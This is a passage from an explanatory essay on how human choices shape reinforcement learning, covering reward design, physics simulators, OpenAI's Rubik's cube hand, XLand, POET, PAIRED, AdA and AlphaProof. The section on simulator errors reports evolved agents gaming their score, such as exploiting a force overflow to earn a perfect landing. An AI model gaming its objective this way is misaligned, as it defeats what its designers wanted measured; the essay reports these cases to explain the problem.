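Most of Eureka's rewards were only weakly correlated with the human ones, and some that outperformed them went against human intuition. This suggests that the particular terms people choose are less necessary than they might appear, at least for the kind of success these tests measured. Part of Eureka's advantage may come from testing more versions than a person would have the patience to try. People still had to define success so that the system could identify which rewards worked. A measure that counted only speed,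 for instance, would not count it against a reward if the robot dragged its leg.

### When winning or losing is enough

Designers can avoid most of these choices by rewarding only success, as AlphaZero's designers did. This works only if a program can recognise success and the learner succeeds often enough at the start to learn from it.

| Task | Can a program check success? | Does a beginner ever succeed? |
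|---|---|---|
| Go or chess in self-play | Yes, using the rules | Yes, because the opponent is a beginner too |
| Proving statements in a formal logic | Yes, by checking each step | Usually only on easy statements |
| Finding a Minecraft diamond | Yes, by checking the inventory | Almost never |
| Walking to a given place | Yes, but not whether the robot walked well | Rarely |
| Driving to a given place | Yes, but not whether it was considerate to others | Rarely |

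When both conditions hold, a bare reward can be better than a shaped one. Booth and colleagues compared 107 rewards, most of them devised by participants, and the bare reward for not being hungry was the best for two of the four algorithms. When success is easy to check but hard to reach, as with the diamond, potential-based bonuses are a compromise because they let the designer give advice without changing the goal.

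Neither approach solves the problem for walking and driving, because people care about more than reaching the destination. Knox and colleagues list other things that matter in driving, including fuel, wear, comfort, the law and the effect on pedestrians and cyclists. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each, and the right balance may differ between regions with different driving cultures. Similarly, a robot rewarded only for reaching the top of a staircase could get there by dragging a leg, and anyone who wanted it to walk differently would have to change the reward.

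## Physics simulators and the robot hand that turned a Rubik's cube

ANYmal learned to walk in a simulator, so its training depended on a physics engine as well as a reward. A physics engine is a program that calculates what happens when, for example, a foot presses on a stair. It can only approximate the contact between real objects, whereas a program can apply the rules of Go exactly. The engine's developers have to choose which errors to accept, and a robot that trains in it may come to rely on those errors.

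### What a physics engine computes

An engine moves a simulated world forward in small time steps, for example of a thousandth of a second. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, describe three calculations that it makes at each step:

1. It detects which shapes are touching.
2. It works out the forces at each point of contact.
3. It updates the velocities and then the positions.

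The update is Newton's second law, adapted to a body with joints:

M(v_new − v_old) = (τ − b)Δt + Jᵀλ

M describes the body's mass and how it is distributed, v is the velocity of the joints, τ is the force from the motors, b covers gravity and the effects of rotation, and Δt is the length of the time step. λ represents the pushes from the ground and other objects, and Jᵀ converts them into their effects on the joints.

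Without contacts, a computer can solve this equation in a few microseconds, even for a humanoid robot. The hard part is λ, which should obey three laws if the objects are rigid. Objects can push each other but not pull, and they stop pushing when they separate. Friction can't exceed the force pressing the surfaces together multiplied by a coefficient, μ. When an object slides, friction acts directly against the motion. Whether a contact sticks, slides or separates depends on the forces, but the forces also depend on which of these happens. Most engines therefore relax at least one of the laws:

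| Contact model | Engines | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Friction pyramid | Bullet, ODE, PhysX, DART | Equal friction in every direction |
| Relaxed separation | MuJoCo, Drake | Sliding objects push each other only when they touch |
| RaiSim's model | RaiSim | Friction acts directly against the motion |
| All three laws | Some research simulators | A guarantee of finding a solution |

Engine makers also choose how soft contacts are. The weight of a rigid four-legged table could be divided among its legs in many ways, and the three laws don't determine which is right. Letting each contact give slightly, like a spring, produces a single answer. Real materials give a little too, but Le Lidec and colleagues found that MuJoCo, an engine popular in reinforcement learning research, sets the softness to make the calculation easier, without a physical justification.

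The step size also affects the simulation. In MuJoCo's type of model, a sliding object floats above the surface at a height equal to the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient and the object's speed. If the friction coefficient is 0.5 and the object moves at 2 metres per second, the gap is 1 millimetre with a step of 0.001 seconds and 1 centimetre with a step of 0.01 seconds.

Another choice is the solver, which searches for the contact forces. Solvers that deal with one contact at a time are fast, but they failed when Le Lidec and colleagues put a simulated one-tonne cube on a one-gram cube. Common collision-detection methods also need convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, so developers have to build more complicated objects out of convex pieces.

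### A block on a slope

Suppose a block rests on a 30-degree slope and μ is 0.5. Gravity pulls the block downhill with 0.58 (tan 30°) times the force pressing it against the slope, while friction can supply at most 0.5 times that force. The block should therefore slide, accelerating at 9.8 × (sin 30° − 0.5 cos 30°) = 0.66 metres per second squared and moving 1.3 metres in the first two seconds.

An engine with a friction pyramid limits friction separately along two perpendicular axes. If one axis points straight downhill, the block slides as it should. If downhill lies halfway between the axes, friction can reach 0.5 along each, for a total of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. This is more than the 0.58 needed to hold the block, so it stays where it is. Turning the slope by 45 degrees therefore changes whether the simulated block slides, although it would make no difference to a real one.

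Softened friction can cause the opposite error. If friction grows with sliding speed, a motionless block has no friction to hold it, so it creeps down even a gentle slope.

Le Lidec and colleagues implemented the different contact models themselves and tested how much the choice of model affects a simulated four-legged robot. On flat ground with good grip, the robot walked at about the same speed with all of them. On bumpy, slippery ground, its speed differed considerably between models. A planning program controlled the robot rather than a learned policy, but a learner practising on the same ground would have received different experience from each model.

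### Training the hand

In 2019, OpenAI tested whether skills learned in an approximate simulation could work in the real world by having a five-fingered robot hand solve a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes two neural networks trained entirely in simulation. One estimated the cube's position from three camera images, and the other controlled the hand's 20 motorised joints. The control network gathered about 13,000 years of simulated experience in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

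The team built the simulated cube from 26 solid pieces. The faces jammed too easily when the pieces were perfect cubes, so the team bevelled the edges by about 1.4 millimetres. Real cubes also flex slightly. The team tried adding springs to imitate this, but found that MuJoCo's soft contacts, a numerical shortcut, already had a similar effect.

A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, calculated the sequence of face turns that would solve the cube, and the control network learned only to carry it out. The network received one goal at a time, either to give the top face a quarter turn or to flip the cube to bring another face to the top. The team had it turn only the top face because this was much easier than turning the others. Its goals during training were random, so the training did not depend on what a solved cube looks like.

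The network earned 5 points for each goal and lost 20 for dropping the cube. It was also rewarded for how much it reduced its distance from the goal. This reward is almost the same as a potential-based bonus.

### Varying the simulator

Akkaya and colleagues did not expect their simulator to match reality, so they varied it during training, a technique called domain randomisation. A policy that copes with many different simulated worlds is more likely to cope with the real one. OpenAI had used this technique a year earlier to teach the hand to turn a solid block, but people had to choose how far each property could vary. The main new element was automatic domain randomisation, which adjusts these ranges during training. Liang and Kurenkov write in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that the rest of the approach was largely unchanged.

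Training starts in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. Suppose the cube's width later varies between 5.5 and 5.9 centimetres. To decide whether to change the upper limit, the program runs simulations with the width fixed at 5.9 centimetres while other properties vary. After 240 results, it averages the number of goals the network achieved. It raises the limit a little if the average is at least 20 and lowers it if the average is 10 or less.

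By the end, the cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, its mass from 36 to 158 grams and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. The program also varied friction, tendon stiffness, sensor noise, the time step and MuJoCo's settings for soft contacts. For the vision network, it varied lighting, colours and camera positions.

OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), claimed that the technique "removes the need for domain knowledge". It did remove the need to choose the ranges, but people still set the thresholds of 10 and 20 and decided which properties to vary. They chose the properties partly from experience with the hand, and had to add slack in the motors and delays in carrying out commands because MuJoCo did not model them. To cover effects that nobody had thought of, they also used networks with random weights to disturb the hand's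 actions and push the cube, which required much less knowledge of the hand.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the benefit on the earlier block-turning task, where the most a policy could achieve was 50 goals in a row:

| Training | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

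The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, so simulated scores alone would not have shown which was better on the real hand. The comparison is somewhat unfair to human tuning, because the team had not updated the hand-chosen ranges after changing the hardware. A year earlier, with carefully tuned ranges, the real hand had averaged 18.8. The longest automatic run beat that score too, but with much more training.

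The control network had a memory, which helped it adapt to each simulated world. Akkaya and colleagues trained a separate network to predict from this memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, and its accuracy passed 80% within ten seconds of simulated time. The control network had apparently learned to estimate the cube's size as it went along, so it did not have to rely on one fixed value.

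### How often the hand succeeded

For the main test, Akkaya and colleagues chose a scramble that required 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. They started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, since this is as hard as the reverse and easier to set up. Each version had ten attempts:

| Training | How it sensed the turning of the faces | Average goals achieved | Completed half | Completed all |
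|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Even the camera-only version used a motion-capture system to track the fingertips, and the team had cut a corner off each centre sticker so that the cameras could tell how far a face had turned. The team believed that cameras would eventually be enough with an unmodified cube, but OpenAI had given up robotics research by July 2021 (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*).

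Gary Marcus, who had disputed DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as a blank slate, also objected to OpenAI's announcement. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports his main complaint, that the hand followed an existing algorithm and did not work out the solution itself. He also criticised the low success rate and the sensors in the cube. He called the work impressive but suggested describing it as "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

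The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, complained of "bad faith criticism". Its head of robotics, Wojciech Zaremba, replied that the team had weaker results without sensors in the cube. Marcus said that the success rate without sensors was zero for a full scramble, which Zaremba denied. The published results support Marcus, although the hand did complete half the scramble in two of its ten attempts without sensors.

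OpenAI disclosed in the announcement that it had used a solver, Kociemba's algorithm, and Akkaya and colleagues wrote that they were not addressing the problem of finding the solution. But OpenAI began the announcement by saying that it had trained networks "to solve the Rubik's Cube", and the Washington Post reported in a headline that the hand had learned to do so "on its own". Even Wiltz, writing about the dispute, thought OpenAI had taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube". Marcus's complaint about the presentation therefore seems fair.

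### Learning the engine's mistakes

Exploiting a simulator's errors can be the easiest way to earn a high score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who evolve simulated creatures and computer programs. In one example from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that used Euler's method, a very simple way of calculating movement from one time step to the next. Some creatures twitched small parts of their bodies, which built up numerical errors and drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

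A weight on a spring shows why fast movements cause such large errors. Its energy should stay constant, but the simplest form of Euler's method multiplies it at every step by

1 + (2πfΔt)²

where f is the number of swings per second. With a step of a hundredth of a second, a weight that swings once a second has 48% more energy after one second. A weight that swings five times a second has about 12,000 times as much.

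Lehman and colleagues describe several other errors that evolution exploited:

- Sims's jumping creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which set off a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.
- Soft robots shrank to a few cells because their simulator used longer time steps for smaller bodies. Between steps, they sank into the ground, and the force that pushed them out again also moved them along.
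- A program for stopping aircraft on a carrier applied such a large force that the number overflowed. The simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero, which earned a perfect score for a gentle landing.

These cases don't show how common the problem is, because Lehman and colleagues selected the best stories from 90 submissions. Most involve evolutionary algorithms, but reinforcement learning also favours whatever earns the most reward, so it can exploit the same kinds of error. Researchers noticed many of these cases because the results looked absurd. A policy that exploits a simulator's errors less obviously might seem normal until someone tries it in the real world.

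When Akkaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's vision network without randomisation, its estimates of the cube's orientation were wrong by an average of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. Random guesses would be wrong by about 127 degrees, so nothing the network had learned about orientation from simulated images seems to have carried over to real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

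Randomisation should also make it harder for a policy to exploit the physics engine, because a trick that needs a particular step size fails when the step size changes. But all of OpenAI's simulated worlds used MuJoCo's contact model, so a policy could still depend on errors they all shared.

### Correcting simulators with real measurements

Developers can also make the simulator more accurate. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one, and found that the joints moved differently. They added missing tendons to the simulation and adjusted its settings until the movements matched more closely. Over ten trials with each version, the real hand's average number of successful turns on a simplified cube with only two movable faces rose from 4.8 to 14.3. The networks trained only in simulation, but the researchers had used recordings of the real hand to adjust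 the simulator. The training still used no records of human behaviour.

Newer engines could make such corrections easier. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes Newton, an engine developed by NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research. Newton is differentiable, which means it can calculate how a simulated movement would change if, for example, friction were slightly higher. Developers can use this to adjust the friction until the simulation matches a recording.

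But one of Newton's main components is a version of MuJoCo, and Le Lidec and colleagues warn that MuJoCo's artificial softness can distort calculations of this kind. If the new version keeps that softness, developers might change the friction to compensate for an error that comes from the contact model.

Other projects address different choices that engine makers face. *CENIC* (2025) simulates contact with a method that controls its own numerical error, which should make results depend less on a step size somebody picked in advance. *Alloy* (2026) introduces an engine for robot learning that handles several kinds of material. *FlashNeRD* (2026) uses a neural network to model how robots move, including when they are in contact with objects. Such a network would probably copy an engine's shortcuts if it learned from that engine, but training it on measurements of real robots could avoid this.

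### Knowledge of matter and knowledge of people

A physics engine contains a lot of human knowledge, including Newton's laws, rules for friction and shortcuts that engineers find useful, but hardly any of it is about people. Friction doesn't depend on what anyone believes or wants, and engineers of another species would need similar rules. The shortcuts might suggest that the engine's makers had limited computing power, but a network trained in only one engine can't distinguish a shortcut from a law of nature.

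The objects in a simulation can also contain information about people. OpenAI's robot hand has five fingers, and their joints bend in a similar order to a human finger's. The cube is a convenient size for human hands, and its coloured stickers are meant for human eyes. Stairs, door handles and scissors reflect the size and shape of the people who use them.

A network that practised with enough of these objects could learn something about human reach, grip and stride, though it would have no reason to connect these facts with people. It would learn much less about human minds. For example, it could learn that a door with a lock sometimes doesn't open, but not that people fit locks to keep others out. It could learn more if the simulator came from a network trained on videos of people, because the videos would also show how people behave.

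## Generated worlds: XLand and other automatically produced training tasks

OpenAI varied the physics around a single task, turning the faces of a cube. In 2021 DeepMind introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground in which a program generates the tasks as well. XLand has far more possible games than any agent could play. People shape the training through the design of the generator, which determines what kinds of task can exist, and through the rule for choosing which tasks to train on.

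### How XLand builds a task

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) defines a task as a world, a goal for each of up to three players, and the programs that control the learner's opponents or partners. To make a world, the generator fills a rectangular grid with ready-made tiles, such as ramps and flat floors at six heights, following rules about which tiles fit together. It then adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. The learner sees the world through a first-person camera and can carry objects. It also has one of two gadgets. The first freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the second removes an object or player for three seconds.

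A goal is a statement about the state of the world. A game lasts 900 time steps, and a player earns a point for every step in which its goal is true. DeepMind's researchers supplied four relations for writing goals: being near something (within a metre), seeing it, holding it, and being on a floor of a given colour. Goals can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is "I see my opponent" and the hider's is "my opponent does not see me".

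Random combinations almost never produced a fully competitive game. Stooke and colleagues wanted games across the range from cooperation to competition, so they added a search that edits the goals until a game has roughly the intended amount of each.

### What the number of tasks measures

Goals can mention nine objects (three colours of cube, sphere and pyramid), two players and six colours of floor. The four relations then give 212 basic statements:

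| Relation | What it can connect | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Any two objects, or a player and an object | 54 |
| See | Two objects, a player and an object in either direction, or one player and the other | 74 |
| Hold | A player and an object | 18 |
| On | A player or object and a floor colour | 66 |

Three of the 212 statements can be joined with "and" in 212 × 211 × 210 / 6 = 1,565,620 ways. Choosing three of these combinations and joining them with "or" gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ goals. Giving one goal to each of two players makes about 4 × 10³⁵ games, without using "not". Stooke and colleagues, who count somewhat differently, put the number above 10³⁷. They also estimate that a world of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

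These numbers are a poor measure of how free the system is from human choices. If DeepMind had added a fourth colour of object, the 212 statements would have become 314 and the number of games would have grown about 1,200 times. Yet a learner that can find a purple sphere would gain almost nothing from also having to find a green one. The headline figure also overstates the range of games DeepMind generated, because each game used at most six different statements across all its goals. By a similar count, there are fewer than 10²⁴ two-player games within that limit.

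XLand's goals are limited to where things are, and who can see or hold them, at the present moment. No goal depends on what happened earlier, how a player did something or what another player intended. Someone would have to write a new relation to include any of these, no matter how many games the existing four can produce.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the learner anything. Before training on a task, DeepMind's system therefore plays it ten times with the current agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It keeps the task if it passes three tests, shown here with thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give as illustrations:

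- The agent has not already mastered the task (it never scores more than 450 of the 900 points).
- The agent reliably does better than the random player (by at least 2 points in every game).
- The random player does badly (fewer than 5 points on average).

The system adjusted the real thresholds during training. It trained several agents at once and sometimes replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one, with slightly altered thresholds. People still decided what "stronger" meant. In the later stages, to count as stronger, an agent had to at least match its rival at three points in the range of its scores, so that excellent results on some tasks could not make up for failure on many others.

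In one experiment, removing the selection rule cut the agent's score on its weaker tasks by about 65%. Early in training, an agent with neither the rule nor a special reward for exploration learned nothing useful. Part of the final performance also came from a network designed around XLand's goals. When a goal contains alternatives joined by "or", the network estimates separately how well the agent would do by pursuing each one.

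The final agent scored at least one point in 95% of the test tasks, and the rest were impossible even for a person. One point out of 900 is a low standard, but the agent also averaged 585 points on 42 held-out tasks that people had written, which is at least 65% of the best possible score.

Many of the hand-written tasks came from playground and video games, including hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill. Others could not have come up in training. In one of these, the agent had to reach an upper floor that had no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may just move objects around when it has no better plan. Still, the example is some evidence that its skills extended beyond the tasks the generator could produce.

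### POET and PAIRED

XLand drew on earlier work on automatic curricula, in which a program adjusts the training tasks as the learner improves. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a simulated two-legged walker on a two-dimensional obstacle course. POET starts with level ground and repeatedly makes altered copies of its courses, each with its own walker. It also tries walkers from one course on the others, in case a skill learned on one is useful on another.

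The resulting courses were too hard to learn directly. Wang and colleagues took three of them, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps, and trained new walkers on each from scratch with the same learning method. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's walkers had passed 230 on all three. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles because they lost 100 points for falling.

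POET generated the courses, but Wang and colleagues chose the kinds of obstacle. They let it change five properties: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. They also set the size of each change, the maximum values and the reward for walking. POET could make altered copies of a course once its walker scored 200, and it kept a copy only if that walker scored between 50 and 300 on it. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, notes that the original would need redesigning for any new kind of task.

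PAIRED replaces fixed limits on difficulty with a comparison between two agents. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, train a learner, a second agent and a generator that builds mazes for both. The generator's reward is

regret = second agent's score − learner's score

In decision theory, regret is the gap between what somebody achieved and the best they could have achieved. The second agent's score stands in for that best result, which nobody knows. Suppose solving a maze earns up to 1 point, with less for taking longer:

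| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost empty | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long labyrinth | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The generator gets no reward for impossible mazes or for mazes that both agents solve equally well. It gets the most reward for the maze with a short detour, which is the easiest one the learner still fails. Once the learner solves mazes with detours, the generator has to build harder ones.

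Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes that a person had designed. PAIRED's learners solved one, called Labyrinth, in 40% of trials and another, called Maze, in 18%. When the generator was rewarded only for making the learner fail, learners solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and Maze in 0%. Learners trained on random mazes solved neither.

The comparison removes the need to set a difficulty threshold, but developers still have to supply the environment and specify which parts the generator can change. Here, the generator could place the walls, the starting point and the goal, but people had decided that the learner should look for a goal. The estimate of regret also depends on the second agent. If neither agent can solve a solvable maze, the generator gets no reward for it, just as it would get none for an impossible maze.

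### AdA: learning a new task within minutes

DeepMind combined regret with a richer version of XLand to train AdA, short for "adaptive agent". *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes the added "production rules", which make objects appear and disappear. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and leave a purple cube. The generator chains up to four such rules leading to the goal, then adds distracting objects and rules that destroy something the agent needs. It can also hide the rules, so the agent has to experiment.

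AdA gets several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. At test time its network's weights stay fixed, but its memory carries over between attempts, so it can use what it has just found out. The memory is wiped before each new task.

The team estimated that the new XLand could generate at least 10⁴⁰ tasks. AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 500,000 games with 50,000 worlds. Agents trained on this pool did better than agents trained on 200 million tasks. Choosing tasks by estimated regret worked better than using a filter like the original XLand's, and both worked much better than choosing at random.

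AdA improved with extra attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. The team also wrote 30 single-player tasks and gave them to AdA and to 100 people, who had first completed 23 practice tasks. On most of the 30 tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's over the first few attempts. The people reported delays in the game's response, which may have lowered their scores.

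People could solve a task that involved using one object to move another, but AdA could not. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The task generator was therefore probably a large part of the reason AdA failed, although the team did not test this by making such tasks more common.

AdA did not train on the written tasks, but DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team also used scores on them to choose the hyperparameters for its best agent. People find these tasks intuitive, so the choice depended partly on a human idea of what an adaptable agent should be able to do.

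### Does open-ended learning need a human sense of what is interesting?

Learning progress, the rate at which the learner is improving, is an alternative to regret for finding useful tasks. A task is worth continuing if the learner's success rate on it has recently risen from 20% to 50%, but not if the rate is stuck at 0% or 100%. Learning progress also avoids the problem of the television in the virtual maze, because a learner never gets better at predicting random channels.

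*OMNI* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is not enough for open-ended learning, in which a system should keep acquiring new skills indefinitely. A large space of tasks contains endless variations, such as collecting five pieces of wood, then six, then seven, and a learner may make real progress on each without gaining much. The learner needs tasks that are interesting as well as learnable, but nobody has defined "interesting" precisely enough to measure it. Zhang and colleagues propose using a language model to judge the tasks, arguing that it has learned what people find interesting from the text they wrote.

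The researchers tested this in environments including Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft, after adding many trivial variations and impossible tasks. Learning progress steered the agent away from the impossible tasks but not the trivial ones. Agents did better when a language model also filtered out the tasks it classified as uninteresting. This is good evidence that the filter helps when a task space is full of repetition. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were trivial, so the test partly measures whether the language model's classifications match theirs.

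*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) gives the language model a larger role. The model writes new tasks as code, so it is not limited to a list of relations or obstacles. It then compares each task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges it by criteria such as whether it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. The paper likens this to researchers checking the literature before they publish. Human text enters the training indirectly, through the language model, as it did when GPT-4 wrote rewards for robots.

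The experiments do not show that the sense of interest has to be human. POET already gave priority to courses that differed from earlier ones, using a numerical measure of difference. A system could also measure whether training on one task improves performance on others, which would show, without relying on human taste, that the seventh piece of wood is a waste of time. This would require extra training and testing for every candidate task, as well as a set of other tasks to test on, which a person or another system would have to choose. A language model may be most useful as a substitute that takes less computation.

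XLand and AdA did not need a language model, but their designers had already built a space in which many tasks were worth learning. Wider spaces require more outside judgment. In a space of all possible code, for example, almost any program could define a task, but most of those tasks would be pointless.

### Kinetix and worlds learned from video

*Kinetix* (2024) combines simple rules with a very large number of generated tasks. Its worlds are two-dimensional arrangements of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. This is enough to represent walking, grasping and simple video games. After training on tens of millions of random arrangements, an agent could solve some human-designed levels it had never seen. It also learned difficult new levels faster than an agent starting from scratch.

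Kinetix chooses its training levels by success rate. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's value for training is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50% and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. This formula doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which levels are interesting, but people chose the list of parts and the single goal. An agent trained this way can discover a great deal about balance and leverage, but only what the parts can express.

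Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, is a neural network trained on video. It generates a world from a written description, without a predefined list of parts, and updates the picture as a user or an agent moves around. Nobody has to program the world's physics or build its objects, so a developer could produce a warehouse, a forest or a busy street by typing a sentence.

However, the network that generates these worlds learned how things look and move from videos that people chose to make, which show kitchens and streets far more often than places people rarely film. If the videos show people, their habits become part of the environment, so an agent trained there still depends on human data even though it learns only from its own actions. The same is true of Dreamer 4, but not of MuZero, whose learned model came from its own games.

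A learned world can also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Engineers can inspect a physics engine's equations and find the shortcut that lets a block stick to a slope, but a video model has no such equations to inspect. A scene it generates may look right and still give the wrong result when an agent pushes something.

### Sutton's objection to simulators

Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks built worlds are the wrong place to look for general intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore know the world only approximately and has to keep correcting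 what it knows.

The objection has little force for Go or chess, where the program's rules define the game completely, but it matters for systems that have to work outside the simulator. Generating more tasks does not answer it, because 10⁴⁰ arrangements of the same shapes and relations are still much simpler than an ordinary kitchen. AdA's trouble with tools is a small example of the same problem, and it arose in a world that differed from AdA's training only in how often one kind of situation came up.

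AdA also suggests a partial reply, which is that a simulator doesn't have to contain everything an agent will meet if it can teach the agent how to investigate unfamiliar things. OpenAI's robot hand relied on something similar. But AdA's memory covers only about four minutes of play and is cleared after each task, so it cannot build up knowledge over weeks, as Sutton wants agents to do. Nobody has shown that learning to experiment with coloured shapes prepares an agent to experiment with chemicals, markets or languages.

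For a company like Ineffable Intelligence, the difficulty depends on what the system is supposed to discover. A built world could be enough for discovering new mathematics or general methods of solving problems. It could not supply facts its builders left out, such as the properties of an unknown material. The system would have to get those from the real world, from recordings, or from a simulator whose makers had already put them in.

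## Formal mathematics: axioms, libraries and the choice of theorems

Formal mathematics is an artificial world, but Sutton's objection to simulators has little force there. A few axioms and rules define it completely, and a program can check every result exactly, so a learner has no equivalent of a physics engine's errors to exploit. People still choose the axioms, the definitions and the statements worth proving. Systems that find their own proofs differ greatly in how much of this material people give them.

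### A short proof in Lean

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language and checking every step. The file below, written for a proof assistant called Lean, defines doubling and then proves that doubling a sum is the same as doubling each part and adding the results.

```lean
import Mathlib

def twice (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n + n

theorem twice_add (a b : ℕ) : twice (a + b) = twice a + twice b := by
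  unfold twice
  exact add_add_add_comm a b a b
```

- The `import` line loads Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.
- The `def` line is a definition. It introduces the name `twice` for a function on the natural numbers, ℕ.
- The `theorem` line states what the file will prove.
- `unfold` is a tactic, a small program that writes part of a proof. It replaces `twice` with its definition, which leaves (a + b) + (a + b) = (a + a) + (b + b) to prove.
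- `exact` is another tactic. It finishes the proof with a lemma from Mathlib, meaning a proved statement that other proofs can cite. This lemma states that (p + q) + (r + s) = (p + r) + (q + s).

The tactics produce a complete proof, which Lean's kernel, a small program, checks against the rules of the logic. A faulty tactic can fail to find a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof depends on. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) advises reviewers to check that a proof uses no axioms beyond three standard ones. One of the three allows picking an element from any nonempty collection.

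The kernel cannot check whether a definition means what its name suggests. If the file defined `twice n` as n + n + 1, Lean would accept the definition and reject only the theorem. Rothgang therefore warns that people still have to review definitions.

As of August 2026, Mathlib has 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, and 770 people have contributed. Its 28 maintainers decide what to accept. At the end of 2021, the library had 72,847 theorems and 209 contributors, according to the Lean community's *2021* review.

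### Three layers of human input

The example contains three kinds of human choice, and a system can do without some of them while depending on the others:

| Layer | In the example | A choice that people made |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | The kernel's rules and the axioms | Mathlib uses classical logic, which allows a proof that something exists without a way to construct it |
| Definitions and lemmas | Natural numbers, addition, `twice`, the lemma from Mathlib | Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space and treats it as a case of something more general |
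| Problems | The statement about doubling a sum | Developers train and test on textbook exercises and competition questions |

Some of the choices in a formal library are pure convention. Mathlib, for instance, defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0. This lets other theorems omit the assumption that the integral exists, but a program that learned calculus from Mathlib would learn the convention too.

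The middle layer is also highly selective. *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (2014) points out that large formal libraries contain millions of small inference steps, each proving a statement, but people name and reuse only a tiny fraction of these statements. A list of named lemmas therefore records what its makers found useful.

### AlphaProof: a million human problems

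AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. A position is what remains to be proved, a move is a proof step, and Lean checks whether the proof is complete. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reported that the system teaches itself by trial and error "without human intervention".

That description fits the search for proofs but not the rest of the system. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). It also learned from proofs that people had written. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) lists it among the provers that rely on existing formal libraries or proof data.

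To train AlphaProof, DeepMind collected about a million problems written in ordinary mathematical language. A version of its Gemini language model translated them into Lean, producing a training set of 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). An inaccurate translation could still be useful, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean could check either result. AlphaProof then trained on each verified proof.

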